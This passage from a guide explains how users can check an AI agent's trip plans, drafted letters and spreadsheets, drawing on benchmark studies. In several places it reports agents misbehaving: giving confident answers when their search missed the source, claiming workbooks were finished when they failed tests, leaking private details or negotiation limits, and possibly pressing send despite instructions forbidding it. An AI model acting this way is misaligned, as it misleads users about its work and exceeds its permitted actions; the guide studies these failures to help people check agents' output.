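The user can check the agent's assumptions next. The agent may have listed some of them, and the user can find others by asking what the request left open. This request didn't say where the family lives, which days they would visit or what to do if a price was missing. The user can settle the first two without reading the trace. It also helps to separate requirements the agent found were not met from those it couldn't confirm. In the second study, one participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed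 what the agent hadn't been able to find.

The last step is to decide which evidence to open, and a little arithmetic can help. If an adult ticket costs *a*, the older child's ticket *c*, the younger child's ticket *t* and the passes *P* in total, then the family saves

4 × (2*a* + *c* + *t*) − *P*

A $5 error in the older child's price changes the answer by $20, while the same error in the adult price changes it by $40 because there are two adults. The assumptions about residency and the day of the visit can affect the adult price, so they may matter more than the missing youth price that some participants noticed. The user should first check the adult price on the official price page, with the right day and residency selected.

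How much more to check depends on the decision. If the agent says the passes would save $200, a $20 error wouldn't change what the family should buy. If it says they would save $15, the same error could mean the passes are more expensive, so the youth price is worth looking up too.

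## Checking a trip plan

A trip plan is easier to check than much of what an agent writes, because airlines, railways, hotels and museums publish the facts it depends on, such as whether a train runs. But a plan also makes claims that no web page shows to be true, such as that the whole trip fits together or that nothing cheaper exists.

### Taking an itinerary apart

The table sorts the claims in a typical plan by what can settle them. The times are rough estimates.

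| Kind of claim | Example | What settles it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The 10:40 train runs on Sunday | The railway's timetable for that date | 1 minute |
| Fact | The museum opens on Monday | The museum's own website | 1 minute |
| Constraint across items | The flight lands in time for the train, and every night has a hotel | The times and dates in the plan, and a map | 2–3 minutes |
| Constraint across items | The trip costs less than €800 | Adding up the prices, with taxes and bags | 2–3 minutes |
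| Entry rule | Both travelers may enter without a visa | The destination government's website | 5–10 minutes |
| Preference | The pace is relaxed | The travelers, when they read the plan | 2–5 minutes |
| Global claim | No cheaper trip meets the request | Nothing settles it fully, but a search can narrow it | 5–10 minutes per search |

Conflicts between parts of a trip plan are easy to miss because each part looks fine by itself. A flight that lands at 1:00 a.m. on Saturday needs a hotel room for Friday night. A 50-minute connection may be enough on a single ticket but risky on two separate ones, since the second airline usually owes nothing to a passenger who arrives late.

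Entry rules depend on each traveler's nationality, which the agent may have guessed, and a stopover can add another country's rules. A mistake can get a traveler turned away at check-in, so it's worth spending ten minutes checking the official page, even when the agent sounds sure.

### Turning a trip into a list of tests

Researchers who test travel agents have to check thousands of plans, so they write these checks as programs. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, set the pattern that later benchmarks follow. They gave agents 1,225 requests and a fixed database of almost four million flights, hotels, restaurants and other records. They sorted the constraints into three types:

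- Environment constraints come from the world, such as a route with no flights.
- Commonsense constraints go unstated. There are eight, including that every place exists in the database, that the cities follow in a sensible order and that no restaurant appears twice.
- Hard constraints come from the user, such as a budget, a room where pets may stay or a ban on flying.

A plan passes only if it meets every commonsense and hard constraint. GPT-4 produced a passing plan for 0.6 percent of requests. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses these scoring rules.

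Some rules for checking a trip plan are matters of taste. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) applies 32 constraints drawn from the travel business, one of which forbids idle gaps of more than two hours between 9:00 and 21:00. A plan that follows this rule would be worse for a couple who want a free afternoon.

TravelPlanner gives its agents clean database records, but a personal agent usually has to find facts on web pages. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits agents to searching a fixed collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States. The researchers also extracted a database of facts, such as train times and opening hours, from the same documents. People checked this database by hand, and the agents never saw it.

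The scoring program looks up each detail of a plan in this hidden base. Numbers and times must match exactly, but names only have to be close. The program then tests 14 relations between items, including whether the first activity starts after arrival and whether the rooms can hold everyone. The lenient budget test accepts plans up to 10 percent over the limit, and a code example in the paper allows 50 percent.

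Finally, a solver finds the shortest route through the places in the plan. The program subtracts the length of this route from the length of the agent's route and divides the difference by the number of places. The result measures how efficient the whole route is, although the shortest route may reach a museum after closing time. The published averages range from about 30 to 200 unnecessary kilometers per place, which seem too large to be actual distances for trips built around one city.

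### What the benchmarks found

The next table shows Xu and colleagues' results for all 11 models, with simple requests before the slash and complex ones after it. The last column covers complex requests only.

| Model | Details that match the fact base | Plans that meet the preferences | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63% / 69% | 64% / 50% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% / 66% | 58% / 45% | 79% |
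| GPT-5-mini | 42% / 49% | 53% / 34% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 48% / 51% | 45% / 33% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% / 53% | 28% / 7% | 79% |
| o3 | 47% / 53% | 55% / 28% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 40% / 49% | 51% / 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% / 45% | 49% / 22% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% / 48% | 46% / 36% | 74% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42% / 46% | 65% / 46% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41% / 46% | 66% / 36% | 79% |

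Newer models have replaced all eleven, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. Agents often got train and flight numbers or exact times wrong. In one case, Qwen-VL-Max found a high-speed train for a different date and put it in the plan instead of searching again.

A long trace of tool calls is weak evidence that a plan's details are right. Xu and colleagues link accurate details to more searching because Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which averaged 37 tool calls, had the best score on complex requests. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored nearly as well with eight.

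*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on conversations in which the traveler's needs change. The trips cover 40 Chinese cities. The checks include opening hours, closure days, time between connections and whether the costs add up. This table shows the 11 larger models, scored only on cases where a plan was the right response and the model gave one.

| Model | Feasibility checks passed | Stated requirements met | Preferences met |
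|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 90% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 65% | 61% | 62% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75% | 80% | 64% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 84% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 72% | 58% |
| Hy3-preview | 72% | 65% | 60% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56% | 63% | 61% |

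The seven smaller models passed 43 to 75 percent of the feasibility checks: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4-32B. Several models in the study already have successors. GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.4, GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.1, and Qwen3.8-27B followed Qwen3.6-27B. DeepSeek V3.2, the Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B were already dated when the study appeared.

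The percentages are averages over checks, so Gemini's 88 percent doesn't mean that 88 percent of its plans would work. Gemini handled dates, hotels and party size well. Its plans most often failed stated requirements for transport (24 percent of plans) and attractions (17 percent).

Chen and colleagues also report that 99 percent of Gemini's plans had problems with pace and 97 percent would tire the traveler. Language models playing the traveler judged how tiring the plans were. A test that nearly every plan fails can't help travelers pick out the exhausting ones, so travelers have to judge the pace themselves.

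*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures for whole plans. It tested 15 models on synthetic travel data. GPT-5.6, since succeeded by GPT-6 Astra, got everything right on 46.2 percent of the trips that had a solution, and the median model did so on 6.6 percent. Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the request only hinted at, such as the hotel facilities a family with children would want. GPT-5.6 failed the test for such needs on more than half of the trips where the test applied, but failed no other test on more than about 13 percent.

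### Why a mostly correct plan can fail

Xie and colleagues report two pass rates. The micro pass rate is the share of all constraints met, and the macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet all of their constraints. If an agent writes ten plans that each meet seven of eight constraints, its micro pass rate is 87.5 percent, but its macro pass rate is zero because none of the plans is fully right.

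An agent can meet most of the constraints on a trip and still produce few plans that meet them all. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) lists TravelPlanner results for ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ReAct met 78.6 percent of the commonsense constraints, but only 16.1 percent of its plans met all eight. If each constraint were met independently at that rate, about 15 percent of plans would meet all eight. Only 7.2 percent of plans also met the users' own requirements. In one VeriTrip experiment, GPT-4o met 84 percent of the constraints, but only about 5 percent of its plans met them all.

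A traveler needs the macro rate, which counts a plan as a success only if it passes every check. Eleven correct bookings don't make up for a missing twelfth if that booking was for the only train to the second city. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues fail a plan that includes even one invented hotel.

Errors also spread from one item to others. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) point out that overspending on the first day can invalidate every later day. Their system keeps a shared ledger and rejects any choice that would exceed the total budget. Using a small trained model, it passed 52.65 percent of TravelPlanner's test requests.

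Jeong and colleagues had the agent confirm each constraint before moving on to the next choice. With the same Gemini model, 61.7 percent of plans passed, compared with 7.2 percent for ReAct. Part of the gain came from ordinary software, which removed unsuitable options before they reached the model. A user can do something similar by setting the filters on a booking site before looking at hotels.

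### A four-day trip to Porto and Lisbon

Suppose two people in Madrid ask an agent to plan a trip to Porto and Lisbon from Friday, April 16 to Monday, April 19, for at most €800 including transport, hotels and tickets. The agent returns a plan but books nothing. The details below are invented, and the plan contains two deliberate errors.

| Claim in the plan | Where to look | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
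| The flight to Porto leaves on Friday at 10:00 and costs €130 | Airline | 1 | Correct |
| The Porto hotel has a room from Friday to Sunday for €210 | Hotel | 1 | Correct, plus €12 tax |
| The wine cellar has a tour on Saturday at 11:00 for €40 | Cellar's calendar | 1 | Correct |
| The train leaves on Sunday at 10:40, arrives at 13:40 and costs €62 | Railway timetable for April 18 | 1 | **Wrong:** it runs on Saturdays, and the first Sunday train arrives at 15:40 |
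| The Lisbon hotel has a room from Sunday to Monday for €135 | Hotel | 1 | Correct, plus €8 tax |
| The castle is open on Sunday at 15:00 and costs €30 | Castle's website | 1 | Correct |
| The tile museum is open on Monday at 11:00 and costs €20 | Museum's website | 1 | **Wrong:** it closes on Mondays |
| The flight home leaves on Monday at 19:00 and costs €150 | Airline | 1 | Correct |
| The cities connect, and every night has a hotel | The plan | ½ | Correct |
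| There is time to get from each place to the next | The plan and a map | 1 | **Wrong** once the train is later |
| The total is €777 | Addition | ½ | Correct, but €797 with taxes |
| No cheaper trip meets the request | None | – | Open |

The user finds both errors in ten minutes. Rereading the plan would not have revealed them, because its dates agree with one another. To find the train error, the user has to select April 18 in the timetable, because a general search for "Porto to Lisbon 10:40" would show only that such a train exists. Someone with less time should start with the claims that depend on a particular date or weekday.

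The train error also spoils the castle visit, which was correct by itself. The user could take the later train and visit the castle instead of the museum on Monday morning. This works only if the castle opens on Mondays, a new claim that the user can check on the page already open.

If the agent makes the repair, the user should check the whole plan again. When Chen and colleagues introduced bad weather or other disruptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right kind of response 90 percent of the time. But its revised plans scored only 60 percent on making the necessary changes and 77 percent on keeping to the traveler's earlier requests.

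The check can't show whether the trains will run on time, the hotel is quiet or the castle will close for a private event. It also can't show what the agent left out, such as a better museum or a direct bus. The plan doesn't cover entry rules. Two Spanish citizens need only a valid identity card to enter Portugal, but a traveler with another passport would have to look up the rules.

A ten-minute check does not always save time compared with planning the trip yourself. The trained annotators who wrote TravelPlanner's reference plans took 12 minutes per plan on average, but they worked from a ready-made database. Someone planning the Porto trip would first have to find the hotels, trains and opening hours.

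### What one search says about "cheapest"

The agent may add that €130 is the lowest price for two people flying to Porto on Friday morning with a cabin bag each. The user can test this with one search on a site the agent didn't use, entering the same date, passengers and bags and comparing the final prices. Finding a matching flight for €118 shows that the claim is wrong.

If a search finds no cheaper flight, the agent's claim to have found the cheapest one becomes more likely but remains unproven. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a cheaper flight exists, and a search would find it half the time. After one unsuccessful search, the chance falls to 0.15/0.85, or about 18 percent. A second unsuccessful search would lower it to about 10 percent if that search had a 50 percent chance of finding a flight the first one missed. Two sites that show the same airlines' fares may miss the same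 flight, so a second search often lowers the chance by less.

The user can also work out the most that a cheaper flight could save. Removing conditions from a search never raises the lowest price, so the cheapest flight on a site at any departure time, without bags, sets a minimum for that site. If that minimum is €112 and the agent chose a morning flight with bags for €130, the user could save at most €18 there at that moment, which makes another hour of searching hard to justify. The minimum doesn't cover airlines the site leaves out or packages that combine the flight with a hotel.

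An agent may also report that it found no suitable trip. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tells its planning agent that stopping without a plan does not prove the trip is impossible. Qi and colleagues included 267 provably impossible trips, some with budgets below the lowest achievable cost. They could prove this because they had built the entire database and its prices never change, whereas a traveler has no complete list of fares.

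### Prices that change before booking

Even if a price was correct when the agent found it, the fare may have risen or the room sold out by the time the user reads the plan. The benchmarks don't test for this. Chen and colleagues use fixed reference costs instead of live fares, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results to changing prices or sold-out tickets. An agent could therefore score perfectly on either test and still give the user an outdated total.

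A booking page may list a higher price than the plan even if the agent made no mistake. The trace can show which price the agent saw and when. If the plan's price isn't on any page in the trace, the agent may have estimated it or taken it from memory.

Small price increases can push a trip over a tight budget. Without the museum and with taxes included, the Porto trip costs €777 if the later train has the same fare, which is €23 under the limit. A 10 percent rise in the two airfares would add €28 and put the trip over the limit.

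The user should add up the final prices again just before paying, while every item is still available. If the hotels offer free cancellation, it makes sense to reserve them before buying the flights. If a fare jumps in between, the user can still cancel the rooms and choose another weekend.

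## Checking drafted letters and emails

Reading a draft email before it is sent takes a minute, but it mostly checks the writing. The facts behind the email are in other messages and documents. If the agent never found a relevant message, the draft can still read fluently and the user may notice nothing odd.

### Five questions for a draft

It helps to go through the draft with one question at a time.

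- Recipients and attachments: does the address belong to the right person, who else gets a copy, and is the attached file the right one? Older messages quoted below the reply go to everyone too.
- Factual statements: which message or document does each date, sum and event come from?
- Commitments: what does the letter promise, admit or accept, and by when?
- Private information: what will this recipient learn that they don't need to know?
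- Meaning: does the letter ask for what the sender wants?

Users can check the recipients and facts in a draft by opening another page, but only they can say whether they meant to make an admission or whether the letter asks for the right thing.

### A reply about a deposit

In this invented example, a tenant has moved out of a flat after two years. The landlord writes on September 14 that he will keep €300 of her €1,200 deposit to repaint a bedroom wall. She asks her agent to find their emails about the deposit and draft a reply disputing the €300. The agent searches her mailbox for "deposit", opens three messages and writes:

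> Dear Mr. Almeida, Thank you for your message of September 14. I returned the keys on August 28, so the 30 days for refunding my deposit end on September 27. I understand that repainting the bedroom wall is my responsibility, but €300 seems high for one wall. Please send me an invoice for the work and refund the balance.

| Check | What the tenant does | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients and attachments | Compares the address with his earlier messages | Correct | ½ |
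| Factual statements | Looks for the source of each date and sum | **Wrong:** no message mentions August 28, and the signed handover form says August 31 | 4 |
| Commitments | Marks every promise, admission and acceptance | **Wrong:** she never meant to accept responsibility for the wall | 1 |
| Private information | Asks what the landlord would learn from the letter | Nothing he shouldn't know | ½ |
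| Meaning | Compares the letter with what she wants | **Wrong:** it asks for a smaller deduction, and she wants the full deposit | 1 |

The invented date also made the deadline wrong, because under the lease, the 30 days start when the keys are returned. The concession came from the agent's assumption that "disputing the €300" meant disputing the amount, when it could also mean disputing that she owes anything.

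After seven minutes, the tenant has a letter with the right dates and no concession, but it still lacks her best argument. Two weeks into the tenancy, the landlord emailed her about the boiler and added that she needn't worry about the marks on the bedroom wall, because they were there before she moved in. The agent's search missed that email because it doesn't contain the word "deposit".

This is the hardest of the three errors to find. The tenant can read the wrong date and the concession in the draft and question them, but nothing in the draft points to the missing email. Reviewers of medical notes have the same difficulty. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognize what is absent.

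The tenant has to search the mailbox again in a different way to find the email. A search for "wall" would take seconds but could miss other wordings, so it's safer to list every message to or from his address. If there are 64, skimming them at eight seconds each takes about nine minutes, longer than all the other checks together. That is reasonable with €300 at stake, and she would have had to do much of the same search to write the letter herself. The search would still miss a text message, a deleted email or a note from a letting agency.

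### Invented facts and missing emails

Agents often don't say when they have failed to find an email. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-terra 400 questions about the email archive of the energy company Enron, and reworded each question in up to ten ways. A search program picked five emails from the relevant inbox, and the model had to answer from them in one sentence.

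The model answered 92.8 percent of the original questions correctly. Across all the wordings, the search missed the email with the answer in 237 cases. In 74.3 percent of these, the model gave a confident answer anyway, and in 23.2 percent it reported that the information wasn't there. The one-sentence limit may have discouraged it from adding a caveat.

In another 118 cases, the model had the right email but a grader marked its answer wrong. Of these answers, 54 contained something the email didn't support, and 24 came from one of the other four emails. Chen and colleagues attributed 21 of the 118 to faulty reference answers or overly strict grading.

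The wording of the request also affected whether the agent did the work. On 90 email tasks in a simulated office, the same model succeeded 90.7 percent of the time with the original wording, 80 percent when the request only hinted at what the user wanted, and 78.5 percent when the wording was formal. It took no action in 12.2 percent of tasks with formal wording, compared with 0.4 percent with the original. A direct request such as "List every message from this address" is therefore better than an indirect one such as "I was wondering whether he ever mentioned the wall."

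Finding the right messages may be harder for agents than writing new ones. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 206 tasks in an invented mailbox with only 65 messages. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5 percent of the tasks, although 99.7 percent of its tool calls ran without an error. It passed 11 of the 15 writing tasks but only 14 of the 39 reading tasks. The two groups of tasks may not be equally difficult, each model had only one attempt, and all eight models now have successors.

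Invented details also appear when the user supplies the documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found invented or unsupported content in 12 of 40 answers. The rate ranged from 2 of 15 answers for Google's NotebookLM to 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. An answer with one such error usually had several, so finding one invented date in a letter is a good reason to check every other fact in it against the documents.

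None of these studies counted invented facts in finished letters that people had asked an agent to write, so the rate for a letter to a landlord is unknown.

### What the recipient shouldn't learn

Whether a detail is private depends on who receives it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity, the principle that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. A tenant's bank details belong in a letter to the landlord who owes her a refund, but her medical appointments don't, even though the agent may have found both in the same mailbox.

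*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models in 117 scenarios. In each, an agent had access to someone's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps, and had to pass on some of the contents while leaving out the rest. Nobody tried to trick the agent. On average, the models disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9 percent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent, although both included the required information in most of their messages.

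In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a contact called Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent her all twelve items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. A user who checked only whether the update was complete would have approved it.

Goel and Gurevych describe their scenarios as a stress test. They generated them with a search that favored scenarios in which other models leaked information, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. The rate was much lower in a study by Tse and colleagues, summarized in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from teenagers' patient accounts and disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But when a parent or other representative had written the message, the model recognized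 this only 76 percent of the time. It also worked from one patient's medical details, whereas a personal agent may have access to a whole mailbox.

A short instruction can reduce leaks of private details. Goel and Gurevych told three models that, before writing, they should name the recipient and what was appropriate to share with that person. The share of attempted scenarios with leaks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent, and the share of messages with all the required information rose from 63.2 to 86.3 percent. Having another model delete private details from finished messages worked less well, because that model also deleted necessary details.

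In a dispute, the sender's private information includes the least they would accept. If the tenant's letter said she would settle for €1,100, the landlord would have little reason to offer more. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 models negotiate for a simulated person with landlords, insurers and others. Depending on the model, they revealed the person's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. In the simulation, the other side always offered exactly the disclosed limit, which is harsher than AI negotiators usually are. Liu tested only models with public weights, and none of the leading commercial ones.

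A program that blocked unapproved agreements did nothing to stop these disclosures in the one model Liu tested it on. A user who approves only the final settlement may therefore find that an earlier email has already weakened their negotiating position.

A refusal to share information can reveal some of it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes rules that an agent should write "I can't discuss that" without naming the subject, because "I can't share their medical history" shows that there is a history to share.

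### How much people change before sending

Some people send AI drafts almost unchanged. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com in 2023 and found that workers sent most AI drafts to employers with little or no editing. A given worker's applications were more likely to lead to an offer when the worker spent more time editing them, though workers may also edit more when a job suits them. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, participants composed 30 percent of emails entirely from AI suggestions and did not edit them afterward.

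*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) looked at 108 reports that security analysts used to close tickets. The analysts kept the AI's text word for word in 35 and wrote 10 from scratch. When they used part of a draft, they most often left the analysis unchanged and removed the recommended action, which is the part of such a report that most resembles a commitment.

Clinicians change much more. In a hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians started from the AI draft for 58 percent of the 919 messages they sent, but only about a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4 percent of the drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient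 portals* found inconsistent time savings across trials in real clinics. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analyzed 146,000 patient conversations concluded that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing the replies themselves.

Much of this editing adds information the AI didn't have. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery using AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors often adapted them to local practice and the patient's expectations. The doctors also tried telling the AI what to change instead of editing the text themselves, which took less effort but introduced errors. Someone who asks an agent to make a letter friendlier should therefore reread the whole letter, since the new version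 may also concede more.

The amount of editing doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians submitted 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with it adequately despite being experts in the subject, yet 75 percent of participants considered the drafts safe.

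Most of this evidence comes from people writing for work. It doesn't show how carefully people check a letter about their own deposit, when they know the history and any money lost would be their own.

### Draft-only access, delayed sending and automatic sending

The user's settings determine how long an error remains correctable.

| Arrangement | What the user can still correct | How an error can still get out |
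|---|---|---|
| Draft only: the agent saves the letter, and the user sends it | Everything, with no time limit | The user sends it without checking |
| Delayed sending: the letter goes out after a set time unless the user stops it | Everything, until the time runs out | The user doesn't look in time |
| Automatic sending: the letter goes out at once | Only what a second message can repair | Nothing stops it |

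Some errors in the tenant's letter would be easier to fix with a second message than others. She could correct the date in one line, and send the landlord his own email about the wall whenever she found it. Withdrawing the concession would be harder, because he could quote her first letter. If the letter had revealed her medical appointments or the lowest sum she would accept, a second message could not undo the disclosure.

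Draft-only access suits disputes, applications, first messages to a new contact and any message that accepts an offer. It works only if the agent is technically unable to send. An agent using a browser where the user is logged in to their email can press send even if its instructions forbid it. The user also has to remember to send the draft, and can check the sent-mail folder to see whether they did.

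With delayed sending, a message goes out unless the user stops it, so the delay has to be long enough for the user to check it. Thirty seconds is enough to notice a wrong address but not to trace a date or search two years of email. A delay until the next morning gives the tenant time to remember the conversation about the wall, if she reads the letter that evening.

Automatic sending is reasonable for messages that would do little harm if wrong, such as confirming a dinner time with a friend. Even then, the user can limit it to certain recipients and a fixed text, which leaves the agent little room to add a promise or a private detail. None of the studies compared the three arrangements, so it is unknown how many errors each would prevent.

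## Checking a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet can contain many wrong cells and still end in a believable total. Suppose an agent turns a year of bank statements into a household budget and reports that the family spent €31,400. If the family would have believed any figure between €28,000 and €35,000, they would notice only mistakes that shift the total by thousands of euros. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the agent enters a €640 car repair twice and leaves out a €610 dentist's bill, the total is off by €30, but two categories are wrong.

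### How often agents get every cell right

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 321 business tasks. Finance professionals created the tasks by building complete workbooks, then removing parts, inserting errors or asking for a chart. The cell score measures what share of the cells that needed changing ended up with the right value, on average. The task score counts a task as correct only if every cell matches the experts' workbook, including the cells the agent should have left alone. An AI judge graded the charts against a checklist instead.

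The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored as follows:

| Type of task | Tasks | Average number of sheets | Average cells to change | Cells right | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 1.2 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 15.3 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and repairing errors | 100 | 21.1 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making a chart | 24 | 1.7 | 88 | – | 62.5% |
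| All | 321 | 11.8 | 594 | 77.2% | 34.9% |

The task score is lower because one error fails the whole task, which is also why few trip plans met every constraint. But if each cell had independently had a 92 percent chance of being right, only about 0.4 percent of the templates would have been entirely right, and 52.6 percent were. The errors were therefore concentrated in some sheets, probably because agents copy a wrong formula down a whole column and other cells then depend on it.

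In one task, the agent had to calculate a company's ratio of debt to equity. It copied part of a neighboring formula, which also counted short-term debt, and got 0.46 in a period where the right answer was 0.23. Someone who doesn't know the company would accept either number. In another task, the agent wrote textbook formulas for a bank's accounts, but they pointed to the wrong rows, and only 3 of 73 cells were right.

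The low score for repairs suggests that asking an agent to find the errors in a spreadsheet isn't a reliable check. In one workbook, Claude found three places where the same money was counted twice and corrected only two. But these workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and few households keep anything that complicated.

Household sheets are closer to the templates, and many are simpler. The older benchmark from Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* consists mostly of smaller changes, taken from questions on Excel forums. Companies that sell spreadsheet agents now report scores above 90 percent on it. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports 91.25 percent for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* attributes 11 of the remaining failures to real mistakes by the agent, such as a copied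 formula that pointed to the wrong cell. When the agent tried each of those 11 tasks ten more times, it got seven of them right at least half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 has several successors, and their scores depend heavily on the test. The table compares two public leaderboards, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* and the spreadsheet test GDP.xlsx in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*.

| Model | Vals AI | Surge AI |
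|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 22.9% |

Neither leaderboard measures how often an agent will get a household budget right. Users can't rely on the agent's closing message either. *Back to the Future* (2026), a test of agents that create workbooks, found that agents often claimed to have finished when the workbook failed the test's strict scoring. The rate reached 80.7 percent for Claude models and 43.2 percent for GPT models. All the models did very badly on pivot tables, which group rows and add them up, for example to show spending by month and category.

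### Right answers in a fragile workbook

A workbook can give the right answers today and wrong ones as soon as someone changes a number. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, tested for both initial errors and errors that appear after a change, using MBABench-2.0, which they released in October 2026. In each of its 101 tasks, the agent gets instructions and input figures and has to build the rest of the workbook. Most tasks concern companies, but the task types include loan schedules, retirement calculators and comparisons of renting with buying.

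A workbook passes if all its answers are right and it fails no more than a few of 129 quality criteria. These include keeping the assumptions in one place, stating units, writing formulas a reader can follow, and still working after large changes to the inputs. A fixed program checks the answers and 19 other criteria, and an AI judge checks the remaining 109.

Poeltl and colleagues tested more than 20 agents, including several based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16 percent of the tasks. The true share of acceptable workbooks may be lower, because the judge missed about 11 percent of the violations that human experts found.

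For a household, the accuracy of the numbers matters more than this pass rate. The top agents got most of the easy tasks right. On tasks rated medium or harder, the best agent answered every question correctly 59 percent of the time. Across all the agents, the wrong results had these causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
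| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing two profit figures that cover different income |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a share of customers grow past 100 percent |

Misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85 percent of the workbooks with wrong answers from the Claude and GPT agents. Such a workbook can be tidy and free of error messages, so to find the mistake, the user has to compare its rules with the original request, for example by checking how often the salary is paid.

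### How many errors people find

Reading every cell is slow and misses many errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1999 experiment in which the researcher Raymond Panko had students look for errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in teams of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors on average, and teams found 83 percent.

If the three team members had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 95 percent of them (1 − 0.37³). They found fewer, which suggests that people tend to overlook the same errors, much as AI models do. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) obtained a similar result by combining the corrections of people who had worked alone. Averaged over every possible group of three, a group would have corrected 81 percent of the errors.

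*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that individuals in two other studies found 51 and 66 percent of the errors, and that Panko's participants found far fewer errors in long formulas than in short ones. It also cites a proofreading experiment in which people found 59 percent of their own word errors but 76 percent of other people's. People may likewise find a larger share of the errors in an agent's spreadsheet than in their own.

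Few people inspect spreadsheets this closely, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), a later review by Panko. The work is tiring, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends stopping after about two hours and warns that people find fewer errors when they hurry. The checks below take minutes because each one tests many cells at once. Software that reads the finished workbook can do some of them automatically.

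### A loan schedule with the wrong rate

Suppose a user borrows $12,000 at 6 percent a year, repayable over 24 months, and asks an agent for a schedule of the payments. With a loan of *P*, a monthly rate of *r* and *n* payments, the monthly payment is

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Here *r* is 0.5 percent, so the payment is $531.85. Each month, part of the payment covers interest, which is 0.5 percent of the remaining balance. The rest, called the principal part, reduces the balance. In the first month, the interest is $60 and the principal part is $471.85.

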